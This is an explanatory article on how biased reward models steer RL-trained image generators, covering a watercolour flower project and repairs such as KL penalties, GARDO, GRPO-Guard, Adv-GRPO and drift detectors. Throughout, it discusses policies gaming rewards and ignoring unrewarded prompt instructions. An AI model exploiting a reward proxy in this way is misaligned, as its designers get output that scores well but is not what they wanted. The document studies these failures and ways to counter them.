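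Hugging Face made the changes together, so we can't tell from the successful run how much each one contributed. But the run shows that a flat curve is poor evidence about a judge. Anyone who had stopped after the three reward experiments might have concluded that the policy could not learn from HPSv3, even though the same score later worked.

Other faults could have misled someone who trusted the numbers. When a render timed out or a judge failed to answer, the painting got zero. This happened to about 1.5% of paintings across all the runs and 5.2% in the worst one, until Hugging Face began excluding these paintings. HuggingEnvs also describes a loading error that leaves out 700 of the 920 pieces of the trained adapter and produces only a warning. The test after the first successful run hit this error and measured the untrained model. Its results looked just like those from before training,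 so a reader could have concluded that the run had taught the policy nothing.

### Three mixes of personal and common taste

Hugging Face used the new settings to train the policy three times from the same starting model. The runs differed in how they split 0.90 of the reward between the pairwise judge and HPSv3, which reflects the choices of many people outside the project. The table compares the first third of each run with the last third. Paint coverage, which was not part of the reward, measures how much of the canvas carries pigment. The figures for the HPSv3-led run come from Hugging Face's article and the run's model card, HuggingEnvs' *watercolour-grpo-hps-led*.

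| | HPSv3 only | HPSv3-led | Judge-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of pairwise judge | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Weight of HPSv3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Steps | 60 | 110 | 110 |
| Mean reward | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.82 | 0.45 to 0.72 |
| Share of comparisons won | not used | 0.43 to 0.83 | 0.36 to 0.70 |
| HPSv3 score | 0.57 to 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.56 to 0.77 |
| Paint coverage | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.13 to 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.23 |
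| Paintings with a reward under 0.3 | 33 to 11 | 37 to 4 | 99 to 16 |

The mean rewards in different columns measure different things. Before training, the same model scored 0.407 on the judge-led mix and 0.464 on the HPSv3-led one. It won fewer than a third of the judge's comparisons but got more than half the maximum score from HPSv3, so giving the judge more weight lowered the total.

In all three runs, the policy first learned to stop making near-blank canvases and shapeless washes. The share of paintings with a reward under 0.3 fell from about 21% to 7% with HPSv3 alone, from 13% to 1% in the HPSv3-led run and from 34% to 5% in the judge-led run. The judge-led figures may overstate the improvement, because a painting that passes the gate, earns the length bonus, gets 0.6 from HPSv3 and loses every comparison has a reward of only 0.28 in that run, compared with 0.46 in the HPSv3-led run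 and 0.64 with HPSv3 alone. Some of the 99 paintings counted as bad in the judge-led run may therefore have been decent flowers that lost to better ones.

Hugging Face estimates that, with HPSv3 alone, improvement in the good paintings added only 0.03 to the mean reward, and about three quarters of the gain came from fewer failures. HuggingEnvs splits the gain differently and attributes almost all of it to fewer failures. In the runs with the pairwise judge, improvement in the good paintings added 0.16 (HPSv3-led) and 0.12 (judge-led). These two estimates are partly circular, because the judge both trained the policy and scored the improvement. All the paintings are public, so anyone could check this by having the judge compare the last paintings from the HPSv3-only run with the pool.

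Paint coverage is better evidence that the pairwise judge changed the pictures, since nobody rewarded it directly. Coverage doubled in both runs with the judge and rose by about a third in the HPSv3-only run. That run was shorter, but this probably does not explain the whole difference. If it had continued at the same pace for as long as the other runs, its coverage would have reached about 0.17, well below their 0.23 and 0.30.

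However, giving the judge more weight did not increase this effect. The HPSv3-led run ended with the highest coverage and won more comparisons than the judge-led run, although each win added only half as much to its reward. Under the judge-led run's formula, the last third of the HPSv3-led run would have scored about 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the judge-led run. This is probably because HPSv3 gave a steadier signal early on, which helped the policy produce flowers good enough to win comparisons. The judge-led run was nearly flat for its first thirty steps. With only one run per mix, chance could also account for some of the gap.

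HPSv3's score rose in all three runs, including the one in which it had the least weight. For a peach hibiscus, images closer to one person's favourites apparently also suit average taste better, at least while the policy is still getting rid of failures. Hugging Face suggests that a policy might stop learning if the designer's style were too far from the average, but these runs did not test such a style.

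### Hard draws and easy draws

The references change from step to step, so the reward depends partly on which ones are drawn. In the judge-led run, the mean reward fell by about half a point between steps 11 and 12. According to Hugging Face, this was mostly because step 12 drew the hardest references of the run, and the paintings from the two steps look similar. The draw can affect only the pairwise score, which is worth at most 0.60, so a fall of this size means the policy went from winning most of its comparisons to losing nearly all.

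Unlike in Narreddi's loop, the judge compares all eight paintings in a step with the same four references, so references that are hard to beat lower all eight rewards together. For this reason, Hugging Face considers its own training mostly safe but the reward curve unsafe to read step by step. However, if all eight paintings lose every comparison, the policy learns nothing from the judge in that step.

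### An instruction with no reward behind it

The system prompt calls for 15 to 30 filled shapes, but the policy averaged between 7 and 9 in all three runs. None of the four scores in the reward measures the number of shapes, and that number hardly correlated with the reward (coefficients of 0.00, −0.14 and 0.07 in the three runs). Programs that came closer to the requested number earned no more reward than others, so training did not favor them.

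Hugging Face says the model is right to ignore the instruction. The correlations support this only for the shape counts the policy produced, and a painting with 25 shapes might look better or worse than any of those. The prompt also includes an instruction to paint each petal two or three times, with a smaller, more opaque pass inside a large one, so five petals would need at least ten shapes. Unless the count misses shapes drawn in a loop, the typical painting did not fully follow that instruction either.

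By contrast, a program fails the gate if it breaks the instruction to paint with p5.brush and not with plain p5 commands.

### Three runs, three looks

The paintings within each run came to resemble one another, but the three runs produced different styles. The author found the strongest convergence in the run with HPSv3 alone, where most paintings ended up with the same colours, even though the run was little more than half as long as the others. The HPSv3-led run produced convincing watercolours, the best of which share a soft look, as if painted wet-on-wet (with fresh paint on a damp surface). The author found the judge-led run the most diverse and artistically interesting.

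So his favourite run was not the one that won most often against his own pool. One explanation is that he valued variety, which the judge cannot reward because it compares single paintings. The judge may also match his taste imperfectly, because he chose the references but Qwen3-VL judges which new paintings beat them. Or knowing which run relied most on his own choices may have influenced him.

The greater variety of the judge-led run also has more than one possible cause. The pairwise judge was the noisiest part of the reward, and noise slows convergence, so the policy may have kept more of its original range because it had learned less. If so, further training would make its flowers more alike. Or changing references may reward different qualities from one step to the next. Hugging Face expects real variety to need a more varied pool. It points to animal paintings that Alex Yango made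 with the same recipe, but these changed the subject as well as the references.

### Choosing a bias in the open

A hand-rated pool makes one source of bias easier to examine. All 178 paintings are public, along with their code and tiers, so a critic can point to a particular flower and say that it does not belong. Nobody can check more than a million choices by strangers this way. Replacing some references also takes much less work than collecting a new preference dataset. The designer can choose the bias instead of inheriting it, which is an advantage when the aim is a personal style, but it is still a bias for a viewer with different taste.

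But the author didn't choose much of what reached the policy. He could select only from pictures that four models had made with feedback from a fifth. The pool contains no human-made paintings because, according to Hugging Face, very few people have published p5.brush works with their code. The judge compares only the pictures, not the code, so photographs of real watercolours could in principle have served as references. But a policy with ten drawing commands might have lost to them every time, and the comparisons might have revealed little more than which picture showed real paper.

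The conclusions about style also rest on one subject, one library, one run per mix and one viewer who knew which run he was looking at. The article shows 178 of the highest-scoring paintings from the two runs with the judge, shuffled and unlabelled, and invites readers to pick their favourites, but it reports no votes. A blind test would need random samples from all three runs.

HuggingEnvs acknowledges that nobody has checked how consistently the pairwise judge chooses when it sees the same painting twice. The pelican project offers some indirect evidence, although its judge answers a checklist about a single drawing. Eight repeat runs with the same judge and drawing gave identical scores. But OpenEnv found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave one drawing 0.639 and Qwen3-VL-30B gave it 0.875, a larger difference than any other source of noise produced. The watercolour runs all used a 30B Qwen3-VL judge,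 so they cannot show how much the image model would have learned from the same 178 paintings with a different judge.

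## Can the judge's bias be removed or held in check during training?

A designer can try to contain a judge's bias by limiting how far training moves the policy, changing the judge, or penalising the style the bias produces. Some of these methods work only if the designer already knows what the bias is.

### Staying near the starting model

A KL penalty is a weak defence against a change of style, and it also slows the intended learning. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. The reward was the score on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether a picture shows the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. HPSv3 and PickScore, which were not part of the reward, served as rough measures of the qualities GenEval doesn't check. The paper also measured diversity as the average distance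 between the encodings of pictures made from the same prompt.

| Training, 2,000 steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.9 |
| The same, with a KL penalty of 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
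| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty, the policy achieved an almost perfect score on GenEval, but its HPSv3 score fell by 3 points and its pictures became more alike. The penalty prevented both problems, but the policy then gained only a little over half as much on GenEval in the same number of steps. Removing the division by the standard deviation, which *Pref-GRPO* blames for reward hacking, helped only slightly in this experiment.

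A strong penalty also makes it harder to learn things that the starting model cannot do. In another test, He, Ye and colleagues trained the model on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The starting model succeeded 1% of the time. Training raised this to 28% with no penalty and 27% with a penalty of 0.01, but only 9% with a penalty of 0.04.

Early stopping also limits the movement. The designer saves versions of the policy during training and keeps the best one, as Black and colleagues did by eye. Choosing it requires a measure of quality other than the reward, and such measures can disagree. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on one preference model at a time and compared saved versions with the starting model. According to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best version trained on PickScore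 won 46.1% of these comparisons, and the best one trained on votes from the Arena leaderboard won 50.7%. GPT-5.4 put the figures at 51.7% and 41.7%, respectively. The choice of evaluator would therefore have determined which of the two models a designer kept.

Early stopping is also limited to the versions that the run produced. If clip art spreads as fast as the drawing improves, every well-drawn version will be full of clip art.

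### Penalising only suspicious pictures

GARDO, the method in the last row of the table, applies the KL penalty to only about a tenth of the pictures, those whose reward looks least trustworthy. For each picture $x$, it calculates

$$U(x) = w_{\text{reward}}(x) - \frac{w_1(x) + w_2(x)}{2}$$

where $w_{\text{reward}}$ is the share of the other pictures in the batch that $x$ beats on the training reward. The other two terms are the shares it beats according to the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the reward but only 30% and 20% on the other two scores gets 0.95 − 0.25, or 0.70. Such a high value suggests that the picture may have exploited an error in the reward.

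GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, and at least every 100 training steps, so that the penalty doesn't tie the policy to an outdated model. It then multiplies the advantage of each above-average picture by that picture's distance from the most similar one in its group, so a good picture counts for more if it is unlike the others. Below-average pictures keep their original advantage, so the policy gains nothing by making bad pictures unusual.

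With these changes, the policy scored as well on GenEval as it did without a penalty, and its pictures lost much less quality. But its HPSv3 score still ended below the starting model's, and even further below that of the policy trained with the ordinary penalty. The comparison between the two penalties is hard to interpret because the policy with the ordinary penalty had learned less. A test with DiffusionNFT, a different training algorithm, is more informative. With an ordinary penalty of 0.04, the policy reached a GenEval score of 0.90 and an HPSv3 score of 10.04 after 1,200 steps. With GARDO, it reached 0.95 and 12.17 after 400 steps. Diversity fell from 21.8 to about 14 in both runs.

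Some of the other evidence is less independent. He and colleagues also report the LAION and ImageReward scores as unseen measures, although GARDO uses both to decide which pictures to penalise. The diversity measure uses the same image encoder as the diversity bonus.

GARDO can detect a bias that the designer hasn't named, but only if the other judges don't share it. If all three judges gave flat flowers the same bonus, flat flowers would rank high on every score and $U$ would stay near zero.

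Replacing the reference model also weakens the long-term protection. In the two-style example, a bonus of 0.1 and an ordinary penalty with a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiply the odds of clip art by 2.7, raising its share of pictures from 10% to 23%. If the policy reached that optimum and became the new reference, the next stage would multiply the odds by 2.7 again. After five stages, clip art would make up 94% of the pictures, as if $\beta$ had been 0.02 from the start.

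### A fault in the update rule

Some of the damage may come from the training algorithm rather than the judge. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied Flow-GRPO in *GRPO-Guard*. Flow-GRPO is a version of GRPO for flow-matching models, which, like diffusion models, turn noise into a picture over several steps.

GRPO normally uses clipping to limit how much one batch of pictures can change the policy. For each denoising step, it divides the new policy's probability of that step by the old policy's. If the picture scored above its group's average, the algorithm stops making the step more probable once this ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number. If the picture scored below average, the algorithm stops making the step less probable once the ratio falls below $1-\epsilon$.

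In flow-matching models, the importance ratio has a bias that stops clipping from working properly. In Flow-GRPO, the upper limit never took effect and the lower one did so mainly at the last step, according to the supplement to *GRPO-Guard*. Clipping therefore did not restrain large updates towards high-scoring pictures. GRPO-Guard corrects the distribution of the ratio, after which the two limits take effect about equally often.

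The model trained with Flow-GRPO deteriorated at every stage of denoising. In the early steps, it produced simple, uniform scenes with little besides the main subjects, such as a dog and a table. In the late steps, it failed to refine details and left noise in the picture. A judge that ignores backgrounds does not reward a policy for keeping them, but these results suggest that oversized updates can make the policy lose them faster.

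With GRPO-Guard, the training reward reached a comparable level, while a "gold" score from other judges stayed stable instead of falling. People who compared 100 pairs of pictures on each of two tasks also preferred GRPO-Guard's image quality. The GRPO-Guard runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium used a lower learning rate (0.0001 instead of 0.0003), so slower training might explain part of the improvement. But the rates are not directly comparable, because gradient sizes also differ between the methods.

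The researchers also tested both methods with a KL penalty of 0.04. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO substantially, and GRPO-Guard did better than Flow-GRPO when both used it.

Clipping limits the size of each update but does not change what the judge rewards. A judge that favours flat petals will do so in every batch, so many small updates can lead to the same style as a few large ones. The fault is specific to flow-matching models, so it cannot explain why a language model painted clip-art flowers.

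### Retraining the judge during the run

A fixed judge keeps the same biases throughout training. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Adv-GRPO, which changes the judge as the policy changes. In the main experiment, the policy was Stable Diffusion 3, the judge was PickScore, and each prompt had eight reference pictures.

During training, Adv-GRPO compares the average score of the policy's pictures with that of the references. If the policy's average is higher, the method treats this as a sign of reward hacking and retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image network to score the references high and the policy's pictures low. The policy then trains on rewards from the changed judge, and the cycle repeats.

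Suppose a judge scores flat flowers at 0.8 and the reference images, which are all loose washes, at 0.6. As the policy produces more flat flowers, its average score passes 0.6 and the retraining begins. The judge then learns to mark down whatever distinguishes the policy's flowers from the washes. That would probably include flatness, even though nobody has identified it as a bias.

Training with Adv-GRPO raised the PickScore from 21.70 to 22.78, almost as much as Flow-GRPO, which reached 22.82. When 12 expert raters compared the two, Adv-GRPO won 70% of the time on image quality. But it did not remove the bias completely, since its pictures tended to lose to the untrained model's on image quality, even though they won 72.6% of the time on aesthetics.

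This retraining is impossible when the reward follows a fixed rule, such as the accuracy of text in a picture. For that task, Mao and colleagues combined the text score with the picture's CLIP similarity to a reference. The result beat Flow-GRPO on aesthetics 85.3% of the time, which shows the benefit of a mixed reward rather than a changing judge.

All the reference pictures in these experiments came from Qwen-Image, another text-to-image model, so the judge learned to tell Qwen-Image's pictures from the policy's. Some of the differences between them probably reflect quality, and others may reflect Qwen-Image's typical colours and composition.

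Another experiment shows how strongly the references can affect style. Mao and colleagues replaced PickScore with DINOv2, a general image encoder, and trained a small classifier on top of it to tell references from the policy's pictures. With references from Qwen-Image, the trained model beat the untrained one on aesthetics 72.4% of the time. When the references were anime or science-fiction pictures, the same procedure moved the model's pictures towards that style.

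The choice of references matters more in Adv-GRPO than in Hugging Face's setup, where the pairwise judge's weights stay fixed and a consistent preference for flatness could survive any choice of paintings. Adv-GRPO trains the judge, so a pool of loose watercolours could teach it to give flat images lower scores. A small pool might be enough, since 200 references worked about as well as 1,000 on a measure of similarity to the references. But the judge could also learn to give lower scores to anything else the pool lacks, including good paintings in a style the designer had not thought of.

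### Correcting a known bias

A designer who has measured a bias may be able to correct the judge without retraining it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models for text. They found that biases related to length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on these problems, and that scores also depended on the order of the answers and on styles typical of particular language models.

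They divide the failures into those that a linear correction can fix and those that resist it. Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. If a bias corresponds to a single direction in the space of such lists, given by a vector $a$ of length 1, the simplest linear correction removes that part of the representation:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot a)\,a$$

A linear score computed from $h'$ no longer depends on how far the answer lies along $a$. This can work if a simple feature happened to accompany good answers in the training data and the model learned to reward the feature itself. It works less well if the bias has no single direction, or if that direction also carries information about quality.

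Fein and colleagues report that their correction, mechanistic reward shaping, reduces simple biases of this kind without making the reward model worse, needs few labelled examples and works on unfamiliar kinds of data. Whether a bias can be fixed depends on how complex it is inside the model, so a bias that is easy to describe in words may still be hard to correct.

For an image judge, matched pairs of flat and painterly pictures could supply the labelled examples. The designer would record HPSv3's internal representation of both pictures in each pair and average the difference over many pairs to estimate $a$. But HPSv3 may represent flat petals and clean brushwork in nearly the same way, in which case removing $a$ would also make the judge worse at telling a clear wash from a muddy one.

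Even a perfect correction would only remove the judge's preference for flatness. If the policy already painted flat flowers, training with the corrected judge would not discourage them.

### Penalising a named drift

Another approach leaves the judge's bias in place but withholds the reward that the bias produces. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* first trained FLUX.2-dev with rewards from a preference model and from written questions about each prompt. It then examined 205 failures of the trained model and found two recurring faults, garbled text and a drift towards photorealism. One prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow. The starting model kept to that style, but the trained model's picture looked more like a photograph.

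Because this drift is hard to judge from one picture, the researchers had a vision-language model compare the policy's picture with the frozen starting model's picture for the same prompt. The vision-language model picks the more photorealistic picture or rates the two the same, and the researchers ran each comparison in both orders. They used this detector only for prompts that ask for a non-photographic style.

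Let $z$ be the picture's preference score relative to the batch average, and let $d$ be 1 if the detector finds a drift and 0 otherwise. The adjusted score is

$$\bar{z} = z - d\,\max(z, 0)$$

A drifting picture that scores 1.2 gets 0, while one that scores −0.5 keeps that score. A picture earns nothing for passing the test. When the researchers instead added a reward for passing, the trained model beat the starting model in only 52.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 63.5% with the veto. This is possibly because a reward for passing lets a policy make up for a worse picture by satisfying the detector.

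However, the model trained without detectors won 64.2%, so the veto did not improve the overall result. The model without detectors clearly lost to the starting model on 204 prompts, and the model with detectors clearly lost on 234. Only 92 prompts were in both groups, so the two models often failed on different prompts. Averaging their weights raised the win rate to 66.0%.

Visitors to the Arena leaderboard also compared the models' pictures without knowing which model made each one. The averaged model scored 69 points higher than the starting model, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons between them. The model without detectors scored 57 points higher than the starting model, and the 12-point difference between it and the averaged model is within the margin of error. These overall scores don't show whether the drift became rarer, and each training result comes from a single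 run.

The same work also shows how a check against one fault can cause another. Some of the written questions penalised objects and scenery that were not in the prompt. When the researchers applied these questions to every prompt, the pictures lost harmless background detail, and one background turned flat white. Restricting the questions to prompts that called for strict adherence raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2%. Similarly, a designer who penalised stray marks in watercolours could end up favouring a flat flower on blank paper.

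A detector for the hibiscus could pick the flatter-looking of two paintings. If the starting model already painted flat petals, comparing new paintings with its own would show only how much flatter they had become, so a loose painting from the reference pool would be a better standard.

### Does every added check become a new target?

A general objection to these additions is that training still maximises the final reward, however many judges and detectors contribute to it. A picture with a fault the detector misses scores as well as one without the fault. The new reward is still an imperfect proxy, and the policy that maximises it may have a fault that none of the checks measures. The designer can keep adding checks, but has to discover each fault first, while stronger optimisation keeps producing more of them.

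Retraining the judge doesn't fully answer this objection, because information about what the designer wants is still missing. The policy can produce any number of pictures and get a score for each, but references and human ratings are limited. If a picture is unlike any of the references or rated images, the data may not show whether the difference is a fault or a good new idea.

The objection also applies to checks that don't directly reward the policy. A veto offers no bonus for passing, but a photographic-looking picture that the detector misses keeps its full preference reward. GARDO's additional judges are not part of the reward, but they determine which pictures get the penalty, so the policy can still gain from errors that all the judges share.

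A repair may be enough if it makes painting well easier than exploiting the remaining bias, even if the reward is still imperfect. Training runs are finite, and a small set of drawing commands leaves a policy fewer ways to exploit a judge.

In the tilting formula, the change in style depends on the bonus divided by $\beta$, so the effect of a partial repair depends on $\beta$ too. Suppose a correction reduces the clip-art bonus from 0.1 to 0.02. At a $\beta$ of 0.02, clip art then rises from 10% of pictures to 23%, instead of 94%. But if the designer later lowers $\beta$ to 0.004 to get more from training, the share reaches 94% anyway. Reducing the bias by a factor of five therefore allows a penalty five times weaker for the same change in style. This can be enough for a particular run, but it doesn't protect against unlimited optimisation.

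### Must the designer already know the bias?

The repairs differ in how much the designer has to know beforehand.

| Repair | Must the designer know the bias? | What the designer supplies | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | No | A penalty weight | Biases towards styles that the starting model often produces |
| Early stopping | No | A separate measure of quality | Biases that grow along with quality or that the measure shares |
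| GARDO | No | Additional judges | Biases that those judges share |
| GRPO-Guard | No | Nothing about style | Any bias in the judge |
| Adv-GRPO | No | Reference pictures | The references' own style |
| Mechanistic reward shaping | Yes | Labelled examples of the bias | Complex or unknown biases |
| Detector with a veto | Yes | A question about the fault | Faults that nobody has named |

ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' judge for malformed objects, belongs with the last two because someone had to notice the malformed objects before anyone could build a judge for them.

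Most repairs that work on an unknown bias depend on something else being free of it, such as the starting model, the additional judges or the references. If the starting model for Narreddi's flowers mostly painted flat petals, a KL penalty would have helped to preserve them. His five judges' scores were so correlated that looking for disagreements among them would probably have revealed little. Loose watercolours as references for Adv-GRPO might have worked better, but a designer who deliberately chooses loose paintings already suspects that flatness is a problem.

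Designers can usually identify a bias only after a training run has gone wrong. The researchers built the photorealism detector only after examining a trained model's failures. When they trained a second generator, Ideogram-4, with a similar reward, they saw no clear reward hacking and added no detectors. The same judge can therefore cause visible problems with one policy but not another, so designers have to check the images again whenever they change the policy.
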